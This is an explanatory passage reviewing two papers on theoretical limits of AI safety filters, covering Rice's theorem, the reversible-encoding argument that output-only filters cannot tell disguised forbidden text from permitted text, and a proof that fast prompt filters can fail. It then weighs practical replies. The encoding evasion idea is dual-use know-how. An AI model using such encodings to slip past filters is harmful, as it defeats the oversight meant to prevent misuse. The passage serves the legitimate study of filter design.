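A better classifier should make fewer mistakes, but there are theoretical reasons to think no filter can catch everything. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) presents two arguments about filters that judge meaning.

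The first applies to prompts or answers that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter that had to recognise every harmful program from its text would need such a method. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that judging what a program will do is still difficult in practice, as developers of virus scanners have found.

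The second argument applies to filters that check only the answer. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible change to its answer on request, that the user can reverse it, and that the filter has no information about which change the user chose. It also assumes that a disguised version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden. Any permitted text could then be a forbidden one in disguise, just as "htqi" could mean "cold" or "frog", depending on the key. The filter would therefore have to block everything or allow everything. Real models don't follow every such instruction correctly, although programming tools make the first assumption more realistic. The argument also doesn't apply to filters that also read the prompt.

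*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell all harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals during use and that harmless prompts are varied. It also assumes that certain mathematical puzzles can't be solved without a minimum amount of computing time, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The paper also shows that, for some models and some definitions of harm, even an output filter with more computing time than the model can fail.

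Ball and colleagues prove that models exist for which prompt filters fail, though they concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, but these claims are broader than the proof supports. The proof's main assumption also doesn't cover probes, which use the model's internals. Probes might therefore do better, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

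The most important reply to both papers is that a worst-case result doesn't determine how a filter performs on ordinary traffic. A proof that some prompt will defeat a filter doesn't show how often people will send one. Rice's theorem applies to virus scanners too, and they are still useful. Most misspelled prompts are just typing mistakes, and neither proof prevents a guard from reading "gadren" as "garden".

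The reply is weaker when someone is looking for the worst case. Ball and colleagues note that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed artificial, including one used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, through measures such as limiting access and monitoring users. These measures can still help when a filter misreads a prompt.
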